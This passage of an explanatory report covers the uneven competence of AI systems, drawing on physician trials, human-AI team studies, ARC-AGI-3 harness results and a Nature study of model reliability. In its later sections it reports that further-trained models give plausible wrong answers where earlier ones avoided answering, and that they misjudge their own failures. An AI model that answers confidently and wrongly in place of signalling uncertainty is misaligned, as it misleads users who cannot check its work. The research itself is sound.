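Three trials from 2026 included physicians who worked without AI. Bentegeac and colleagues tested mainly kidney specialists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) had family physicians question a simulated patient by voice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists on cases with scans from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers planted no errors in these trials,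 so physicians who used AI saw only the mistakes the models happened to make.

| | Participants | AI system | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97, mostly in France | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 in Spain, 260 consultations | Assistant built on GPT-4o | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not significantly different from the physicians |
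| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 in the United States | GPT-4 | Below about 68% | 2.5 to 12.2 points higher | 65% to 80% |

The first two trials counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three, while Spitzer and colleagues asked for one diagnosis. They report that GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists, and that its best score was 80%. The best group of radiologists scored 12.2 points above the group without AI, which must therefore have scored below about 68%.

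On average, then, physicians gained from advice that was sometimes wrong. Any harm would be in the cases where the AI failed. In the Spanish trial, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant in the background for physicians who could not see it, and those physicians made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of 47 consultations. Seeing the wrong suggestion therefore seems to have raised the rate of shared errors by about 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37). The AI and the physicians found many of the same cases misleading, so many of the errors that looked like harmful reliance would have happened without the AI's advice.

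The Spanish results also fit the idea that whether AI hurts performance depends on how well people do without it. On the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant, while on the hardest quarter they did 44 points better. But Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well the physicians without AI had done on them, so a case could look easy because those physicians were lucky, which would make the assistant appear harmful. They treat this analysis as exploratory, and one of them works for the company that makes the assistant, so the finding needs an independent test.

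A more precise measure is how often physicians give up a right answer after receiving wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 pairs of answers from 46 physicians, each pair consisting of an unaided answer and one given with a language model's help. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help, but the average hides the harm done by wrong advice. When a physician's own answer was right and the model's advice was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

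Bentegeac and colleagues found far less deference to wrong advice. Physicians in their trial answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, and only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers that matched GPT-5's suggestion, so the rate among answers that differed from it may have been higher. Even so, the trial is evidence against the claim that physicians usually defer to wrong advice.

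Presentation may explain some of the difference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians kept their right answer against wrong advice 92% of the time when the advice had no supporting citation, and 35% of the time when it had one. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format of GPT-4's advice to radiologists, who followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when GPT-4 gave little or no explanation, and in about 30% when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When it listed five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was wrong on different numbers of cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without it, so these figures don't perfectly isolate the effect of format.

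Explanations do not reliably protect people from bad AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from a language model, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. That study's confidence intervals are very wide, so the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

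The consultant experiment left open whether experience helps people resist a wrong answer, but a mammography experiment suggests that it partly does. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions attributed to a fictitious new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve a language model, but it shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even many very experienced people on a task they can do well.

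### Comparing the pair with the better partner

So far the comparison has been with people working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a tougher standard, comparing people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The two standards give opposite results in the nephrology trial. Physicians with GPT-5 were right 57.5% of the time, 20 points better than physicians alone but 20 points worse than GPT-5 alone. On the BCG brand question, the consultants alone were more accurate than the AI alone, so both standards give the same 19-point loss.

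Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The better partner was often the AI, and pairs usually did better than people working alone. Martech Zone, a marketing website, wrongly reported that pairs did worse than "either working alone".

Pairs tended to fall short when people had to make a decision, such as whether a review was fake, and did better when they had to create something. This is probably because people can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, but have to accept or reject advice about a diagnosis as a whole. Likewise, in the BCG experiment, GPT-4 helped consultants write about footwear but led them to the wrong decision about the brands.

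Another finding is harder to reconcile with the BCG study. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, combinations of people and AI are most likely to succeed when the people are better than the AI at the task. Such tasks are outside the frontier by definition, so we might have expected losses. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, designer Josh Clark's summary of the work (Clark, 2024), describes the converse under the heading "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors". People who are good at a task are better at telling when the AI is wrong.

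That skill helps only if the AI is sometimes right when the person is wrong. Across many cases, even a weaker AI will usually get a few right that the person would get wrong. In the earlier worked example, perfect choices about when to defer raised a score from 80% to 90%. But the brand question was a single case. If GPT-4 always named the wrong brand, the best a skilled consultant could do was ignore its recommendation. A task outside the frontier is therefore most dangerous when the AI fails on it consistently and the person doesn't know that it does.

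The meta-analysis is a limited guide to current systems because it covers experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, most of which predate the widespread use of chatbots. It also compares the pair with the higher of two measured scores. When the scores are close and the experiment is small, this makes the pair look slightly worse, because which score is higher partly depends on luck.

The newer physician trials nevertheless show the same ordering. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians with conventional resources scored 75%, physicians working with AI scored 82% or 85% depending on the workflow, and the AI alone scored 90%. In the Bentegeac trial, GPT-5 offered the right diagnosis 178 times when the physician's first answer was wrong, and the physician adopted it only 85 times. Ignoring good advice reduced the physicians' accuracy far more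 than following bad advice did.

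## Why AI competence is uneven

GPT-5 diagnosed kidney cases better than the specialists it was meant to help, while GPT-4 picked the wrong brand from two files that most consultants read correctly. There are at least five plausible causes of this unevenness: gaps in the training data, heavy training on tasks whose answers a program can check, text that reaches the model in chunks, facts missing from the prompt, and poor learning during a long job. Experiments on current models directly support only the last. Experiments on very small networks show that data gaps can't fully explain the unevenness. They also show that the form in which information arrives matters, which makes the chunk explanation more credible. The other causes are supported only by examples and theory.

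### Gaps in the training data

A language model learns from text, and there is far more text about some subjects than others. Karpathy (2026) gives chess as an example in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and he thinks much of the improvement came from a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to the training mix, whereas some people took it as a sign of general progress. Karpathy may well be right, but nobody has published a comparison with a GPT-4 trained without that data.

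Car repair is a more obscure subject. A single car model can come in thousands of variants, and a mechanic needs to know which one they are repairing. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports a late-2026 test in which the best general model, given the vehicle's identification number and the open web, named the exact variant for 20% of cars. Expert reviewers were right on their first pick about 93% of the time (232 of 250). On these figures, the task would be far outside the frontier for general models. However, Partly ran the test itself and sells the specialist model that won it. That model also draws on data licensed from manufacturers, so the general models may simply have lacked access to the right catalogue.

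*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also bases its formal account on gaps in coverage. But *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows that unevenness can have other causes. Tsiokos trained small networks on an artificial game for which he knew the right answer to every position. Each board has five slots containing weights, but only the total in slot 1 matters. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low one switches it off, and a middling one leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the chances that the next board's slot 1 total will be low, middling or high, which are (½, ¼, ¼) when the mode is off and (¼, ¼, ½) when it is on.

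On average the networks did this almost perfectly, with an error more than thirty times smaller than the pass mark. On some specially built sequences, though, their worst predictions were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true chances. The two correct answers are exactly that far apart:

½(|½ − ¼| + |¼ − ¼| + |¼ − ½|) = 0.25.

An error of this size is what a network would make if it had the mode completely wrong.

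In a later round, the networks put 473 boards in the wrong category across three training runs, and 433 of these had a slot-1 total close to a cutoff between categories. Such boards make up under 4% of all boards, but their rarity does not seem to fully explain the errors, which did not consistently go away when Tsiokos added extra boards at the cutoffs. He also trained networks to work out the slot totals as a side task. When he fed those totals into the prediction and left the training data unchanged, errors in the three runs fell from 331, 725 and 637 boards to 117, 43 and 39. The networks had been producing mostly correct totals without making full use of them. They had only about 40,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), so it is unclear how far this applies to a large language model.

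### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a stage of training that became standard that year. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. He argues that ability "spikes" near tasks that can be trained this way. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy lists three conditions for such tasks: the model can start afresh, it can make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process can score each one. A mathematics problem with a known answer meets all three. Advice to a chief executive about which brand to invest in mostly doesn't, because a company cannot repeat the next five years to test different choices.

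The same unevenness can appear within one job. Tests can show whether a program runs, but not whether it is tidy. Karpathy finds that AI-written code often works but is bloated and repetitive. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program of his, they couldn't.

By 2026 he had added that companies must also care enough to build the practice material. The summary of his talk, which a language model wrote and he read before posting, has a rough formula:

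capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value.

Nobody has measured these quantities. Code scores highly on all four, so we can't tell from AI's rapid progress at coding how much the automatic checking contributed. Karpathy also points out that benchmarks are nearly always designed to be checkable, so progress is easiest to see on the tasks that companies can train on. Models may have improved more at strategy than anyone has measured.

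Practice on checkable tasks also cannot explain the well-known failure in the BCG study. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and Karpathy dates the first model trained this way to late 2024. Such training may have made the frontier more jagged since then.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a more general theory, which treats training as a limited budget of adjustments divided among abilities. If most of the budget keeps going to a few abilities, the theory implies that gains will be uneven by at least a certain amount. Effort that goes to one ability doesn't help the others unless they share enough structure to improve together. The proof applies to a mathematical model of training, and abilities in real systems may share a great deal of structure.

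Tsiokos found that training can also damage an ability directly. He took three networks that computed the slot totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained them only on the prediction. After a single training step, they were right in 393, 5 and 518 cases. With steps a tenth of the size, each was still right in at least 1,468. When he kept this training from changing the part of the network that computed the totals, the totals stayed correct in every case.

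### Text that arrives in chunks

Language models receive text as tokens instead of letters, so a model can count the r's in "strawberry" only if it has learned how those tokens are spelled. Models' old mistakes on this question seemed absurd because the task is easier for a seven-year-old, who can see the letters. Karpathy says companies have since patched this example.

Tsiokos tested a related idea by giving his small networks the correct slot totals in two forms. One form had a separate input for each possible total, and the other gave the total as a fraction of the maximum. Both contained the same information, but the networks misclassified 0, 0 and 2 boards with the separate inputs and 317, 121 and 10 with the fractions. This is good evidence that the form of the input can create errors by itself, though it doesn't show how many of a language model's mistakes come from tokens.

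### Facts missing from the prompt

People often know things about a job that they leave out of the prompt. Karpathy's current favourite example is the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models may recommend walking because it is close. People fill in, without noticing, the unstated fact that the car has to be there. In another case, a coding agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although a customer may use different addresses for the two.

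Information may not really have been missing in either case, since models have surely come across both facts in training. The explanation is stronger for private information, such as what a client said on the phone yesterday, because a model can't recover that from a prompt that leaves it out, however intelligent it is.

A user can test whether missing information caused an error by adding the missing fact and asking again. In the BCG experiment, GPT-4 still got the brand question wrong when the prompt contained all the interviews, so missing information can't explain that failure.

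### Losing track during a long job

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of where people still have the advantage, points out that a deployed language model generally doesn't learn on the job the way a new employee does. The model can use what it worked out earlier only if that stays in the text it receives at the next step. The software around the model, called a harness, controls what stays. If the harness discards the earlier reasoning, the model has to work things out again.

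The benchmark introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) makes this easy to see. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and remember what each move does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings switched on. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other compacted long conversations to make room. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

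OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organizers later found much the same with another model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At medium effort the difference was larger, 38.6% against 98.4%. Much of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore a loss of earlier work. Both tests introduced preserved reasoning and compaction together, so they don't show which mattered more.

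Better memory is unlikely to prevent every failure on long jobs. Margondai and colleagues cite a business simulation in which 2025 models got stuck in loops, and these failures had no clear relation to how much text the models could hold. A harness can also contain so much human strategy that it hides the model's weakness. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-made harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one.

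### The profile in late 2026

The best models of autumn 2026 scored almost perfectly on some very hard tests and much worse on others. The table includes ARC Prize's results and Partly's test. Its mathematics scores come from Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, and the remaining rows come from Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*.

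| Test | Model and date | Conditions | AI score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | GPT-6 Astra, September | Epoch AI's corrected set of 43 problems | 97.6% | Not given |
| GraphWalks, tracking links through a very long text | Gemini 4 Argon, October | Comparison published at the model's wider release | 99.7% | Not given |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% | Can solve every game |
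| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter, high effort | 99.9% | Can solve every game |
| Vals Index, work in finance, law, tax and coding | Gemini 4 Argon, October | Agent tasks weighted by each sector's share of US output | 68.9% | Not given |
| CWE-bench, repairing security flaws | Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, October | Version 1 | 68% | Not given |
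| Exact car variant | Best general model, late 2026 | Identification number and open web | 20% | About 93% |

These percentages don't share a scale, so GPT-6 Astra isn't necessarily worse at games than at mathematics. One test may have harder questions. Most benchmark reports also leave out the unaided baseline, so they don't show which side of the frontier a task is on.

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but a typical person may not solve them all. On the previous version, some people solved essentially every task, but according to Margondai and colleagues only 62% of recorded attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% may therefore be closer to typical human performance than it seems. ARC Prize also reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

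Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the 99.9% score depends on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use. That is a fair objection to a comparison between models, but the more practical problem for someone delegating a task is that they may not have the set-up that produced the score. The frontier depends on the harness as well as the model, so the same model may succeed at a task in one office and fail at it in another.

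The scores also go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported.

### Human ability as the yardstick

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe jaggedness by comparing what AI does well with "expectations based on human capabilities", so it depends partly on what people find hard. If the usual diagram arranged tasks by how hard they are for AI, the AI's frontier would be smooth and human ability would look jagged. Karpathy likes a version in which both are jagged in different ways.

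A task can fall outside the frontier because people's skills are uneven, even if the AI's are not. Suppose an AI system is right 70% of the time on every kind of task. A lawyer who is right 90% of the time on contracts and 50% on tax should keep the contracts and delegate the tax. If she adopts the AI's answer on 40% of her contract questions, the loss formula gives a drop in accuracy of 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 8 percentage points. Contracts are outside the frontier for her because she is better at them than the AI, even though the AI is no worse at contracts than at other tasks.

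If this view is right, we shouldn't expect models to become less jagged just because they improve. Better training may raise every score without making a model's mix of strengths and weaknesses more like a person's. The harm can still disappear, because a model that outperforms everyone at every task has no tasks outside its frontier, even if its lead is larger on some tasks than on others.

Human ability is still the right standard for delegation, because the alternative to the AI is usually a person. But some unevenness would remain by any standard. Tsiokos compared his networks with the exact answer, and they still failed on some inputs that followed the same rule as the rest. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* notes that small changes in a prompt's wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The lawyer can learn that she is better than the AI at contracts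 and still not know which wording of a tax question will produce the wrong answer.

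## Why people misjudge which tasks AI can do

Nobody can try an AI system on every task before deciding what to delegate, so people watch it do a few tasks and guess how it will do on the rest. This usually works with a new colleague, because someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. But an AI system may do calculus correctly and get addition wrong, and users who have seen it do the calculus then confidently delegate the addition too.

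### Judging AI as if it were a person

People assume that whatever makes a task hard for a person also makes it hard for an AI, a habit that *Human Learning about AI* (2024) calls human projection. In laboratory experiments with mathematics problems, participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict how ChatGPT would do, although its results had no correlation with how hard people found the problems. The mistake can persist after people have seen many results, and it can lead them to use the AI too much or too little. Overuse fell when the researchers made the AI seem less like a person, which suggests that comparing it with people was part of the cause.

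People also expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and they never formed a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. Its 240 participants each made 30 decisions about whether to accept an AI's output, spread over grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the outputs to fix the AI's accuracy on each task. A participant whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

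Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. A system that corrects grammar well may be a better travel planner than one that doesn't, and it is reasonable to carry a third of the difference over from one task to the other if the abilities are related to about that extent. Carrying over that much is a mistake when the abilities are less closely related than the user thinks, as jaggedness implies.

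Within each task, participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) requires. These estimates were the main influence on whether they accepted the AI's output.

People also project their own preferences onto AI. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what an AI would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, sharing and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose for themselves than to what the AI chose. Someone who lets an AI make a judgement call may therefore expect, with little basis, that it will decide roughly as they would.

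People also misjudge their own performance. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users did better but overestimated how well they had done.

### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. They define a human generalization function, which takes a question and the model's answer and returns a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly. For example, after seeing a model answer a college physics question correctly, someone might raise her estimate of the chance that it will get a school mathematics question right from 60% to 80%, but leave her estimate for a Japanese literature question unchanged.

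The team recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid survey work. Each participant saw a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other covering tasks on which models had done poorly. The team did not name the models in the survey.

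In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change people's estimates. To avoid paying for thousands of uninformative responses, Vafa and colleagues ran the main survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and mostly used those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 judgements. Each of the last 492 combined at least eight people's responses to the same pair, and the team kept these to test its predictions.

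BERT was given the two questions and whether the model had answered the first correctly, and it predicted whether people's beliefs about the second would change. It scored an AUC of 0.81, which is the probability of ranking a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. A simple baseline using only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People's beliefs about AI therefore change in regular patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

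People changed their beliefs about what AI can do more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one. BERT predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour hardly affects how people expect the AI to do on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowers their expectations. This would be a sensible way to judge a student, but an AI system can miscount the letters in a word and still solve advanced mathematics, so people who judge it this way can end up delegating too little.

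### Why a more capable model can do worse

In a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, but in practice people choose which questions to ask based on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still have lower accuracy on the questions people choose to give it.

In one example, a weaker model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out what the weaker model can do, gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The stronger model impresses her, so she decides it can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, an accuracy of 67%, compared with 100% from the weaker model.

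Whether she is worse off with the stronger model depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong answer −α, and a question she keeps 0. The weaker model is then worth 100 to her and the stronger one 200 − 100α. If α = 0.5, the stronger model is better, at 150. If α = 9, it is worth −700.

The cost of mistakes also determines how confident she should be before delegating. If she believes that the model will be right with probability b, delegating is worth b − α(1 − b) on average, which is positive when

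b > α / (1 + α).

The threshold is 50% for α = 1, 90% for α = 9, and 99% for α = 99. A high threshold doesn't protect her if she has concluded from the multivariable calculus that the model can do any mathematics.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. They used BERT to estimate b, how strongly people would believe that a model would answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to the other, then checked whether it did. A right answer earned b points and a wrong one α(1 − b), so a model scored higher when people were confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. They divided the total by the maximum possible, so a perfect score was 1. These are the results for four of the models.

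| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. This is probably because a more capable model more often gets the first question right, which raises people's confidence about related questions, including those it will get wrong. A weak model's early failures discourage people from relying on it. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so misplaced confidence determines the score. Llama-2 (70B), for instance, worked out an economic quantity correctly, which raised people's expectations for basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

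The measured reversal is weaker evidence than the argument behind it, because GPT-4's 0.379 is very close to Alpaca's 0.392 and the published scores have no margins of error. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong, which works out at a little over 60% for all eight models, and hardly at all on how many questions each model got wrong. The result therefore suggests that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than those of a much weaker model. It doesn't show that a cautious user would suffer more harm from GPT-4, and someone who insisted on 99% confidence would probably have delegated few of these questions to any model.

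The survey also measured people's beliefs after they had seen a single answer from an unnamed model. Regular users have seen many answers and know something about a model's reputation, so their beliefs may be more accurate, or at least different.

### Whether errors follow human difficulty

Projection would do little damage if AI systems failed only on questions that look hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether they do in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and open BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models differed in size and in whether developers had trained them further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers.

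Each model did additions, anagrams, science questions, geography questions (naming the largest city within a given distance of another) and text-editing tasks such as shortening a conference schedule. Zhou and colleagues asked every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They also surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100, showing the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50.

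Zhou and colleagues found that, for nearly every model and kind of task, accuracy fell as questions got harder for people. Human difficulty is therefore some guide to AI performance on questions of the same kind. A longer sum, for example, gives both people and models more chances to make a mistake. Difficulty is probably a worse guide across different kinds of work, such as segmenting the footwear market and choosing a brand. It can also fail within one subject, as the mathematics experiments in *Human Learning about AI* show.

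Models that solved very hard questions still failed some very simple ones, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions from the easiest up to medium difficulty, but elsewhere users could not assume that a model would correctly answer the questions that looked easy.

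Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers will naturally trust it to "Add 3913 and 92", but may get a wrong answer. The same model might answer correctly if she typed "3913 + 92 =". The further-trained models were generally less sensitive to such changes in wording, but not at every level of difficulty. Some prompts worked unusually well on hard questions and worse on easy ones.

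### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Most tests count an answer as right or wrong, but Zhou and colleagues added a third category, avoidant, for replies that refused, hedged or did not answer the question. Avoidance fell sharply from the early GPT-3 models to the later ones, rose slightly with GPT-3.5, and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Both right answers and sensible-looking wrong answers became more common.

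Suppose an early model gives 40 right answers, 50 avoidant ones and 10 wrong ones out of 100, and its successor gives 70 right and 30 wrong. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 70%, but the number of wrong answers has tripled. Of the questions not answered correctly, the share answered wrongly rather than avoided has risen from 17% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues found that this share rose sharply as models got larger.

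Zhou and colleagues could also separate the effect of further training from that of size, because LLaMA-2 and BLOOM come in matched versions with and without further training. The versions with it avoided answering much less often and were wrong much more often. The researchers suggest that developers had penalized answers that hedged or looked uncertain, which would produce this pattern.

Much of the early models' avoidance was text that didn't amount to an answer, so it doesn't show that they knew their limits. When later models avoided a question, they more often explained that they could not answer it. Still, even a useless reply from an early model let the user see that she had to do the task herself. A sensible-looking wrong answer gives her no such warning, and it may also persuade her that the model can do that kind of task.

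Models still declined some questions, but these refusals also did little to help users find the frontier. Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs, in a few places, that models declined more often as questions got harder. Errors usually rose at least as fast as refusals.

### How often reviewers passed wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues then asked people to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say that they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct. People made this mistake rarely enough for delegation to be reasonably safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check because the reviewer only has to compare letters. The other tasks were not reasonably safe to delegate at any level of difficulty.

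The article plots how often reviewers accepted wrong answers at each level of difficulty, but doesn't give an overall percentage. That frequency depends on both how often the model was wrong and how often reviewers failed to notice, so it doesn't show what share of errors they caught. More tellingly, reviewers could recognize hard questions, which models got wrong more often, but did not reject more answers to them.

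Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reviewers were not experts. A chemist would presumably catch more wrong answers about chemistry, so the results are a better guide to what happens when people delegate work outside their own field. People commonly ask an AI for help because the work is outside their field.

### What holds for newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either study in full with models from 2025 or 2026. The experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) already thought the *Nature* results might be out of date. Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University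 of Catalonia doubted that many people use language models for anagrams and addition.

Zhou and colleagues published examples from o1-preview and three other 2024 models. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The team picked these cases to make a point, so they show that the failures still occurred but not how often.

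There is little evidence on whether later models fail easy questions. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, recent models answered almost every question correctly, and their errors were mostly on questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing science. Easy questions in that field may now be fairly safe, though the questions that are hardest for models are not necessarily the hardest for people. Karpathy's car-wash example suggests that models still fail some easy questions in strange ways.

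*Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten popular chatbots gave false information in one answer out of three. NewsGuard found that the chatbots no longer declined to answer when they lacked information and were wrong more often than in 2024. This fits the trend in the *Nature* paper, but NewsGuard's questions are probably not typical of what people delegate. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) proposes making models say "I don't know" when their confidence is low. Moros-Daval co-wrote the *Nature* paper and restates its findings without testing them on newer models.

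People can't reliably find out whether a model can do a task by asking it. The Decoder describes a study in which models, including GPT-5, predicted their own failures barely better than chance and consistently underestimated how difficult questions were for people.

Later work supports the finding that one success is weak evidence. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that near-perfect benchmark scores do not necessarily carry over to prompts that differ slightly in phrasing or context. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessments and ran each one three times. Several performed excellently on one run and failed completely on another, so a user who tried such a model once could have concluded that it was reliable.

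The newest evidence on the human side of the problem comes from an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which used scripted outputs instead of a real model. Vafa and colleagues expected the human generalization function to change as people became more familiar with language models, and someone who used ChatGPT daily in 2026 may well guess differently from a survey participant in 2024. But more experience doesn't necessarily lead to better guesses. The BCG consultants who had used ChatGPT for data-science tasks were afterwards worse than the control group at judging which problems it could solve.

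## A model of delegating without knowing where AI is reliable

Even people with no false beliefs about AI can delegate the wrong tasks, because knowing how good a system is on average doesn't tell them how good it is on the task in front of them. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, published in January 2026, University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans works out what a sensible person should do in that position and when a worker and an employer will disagree about it. The paper doesn't fit its theoretical model to data, so its numbers are only illustrative.

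### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. The AI has the exact answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line between the nearest of these points on either side. The density of these points is λ (lambda), so the average gap between them is 1/λ.

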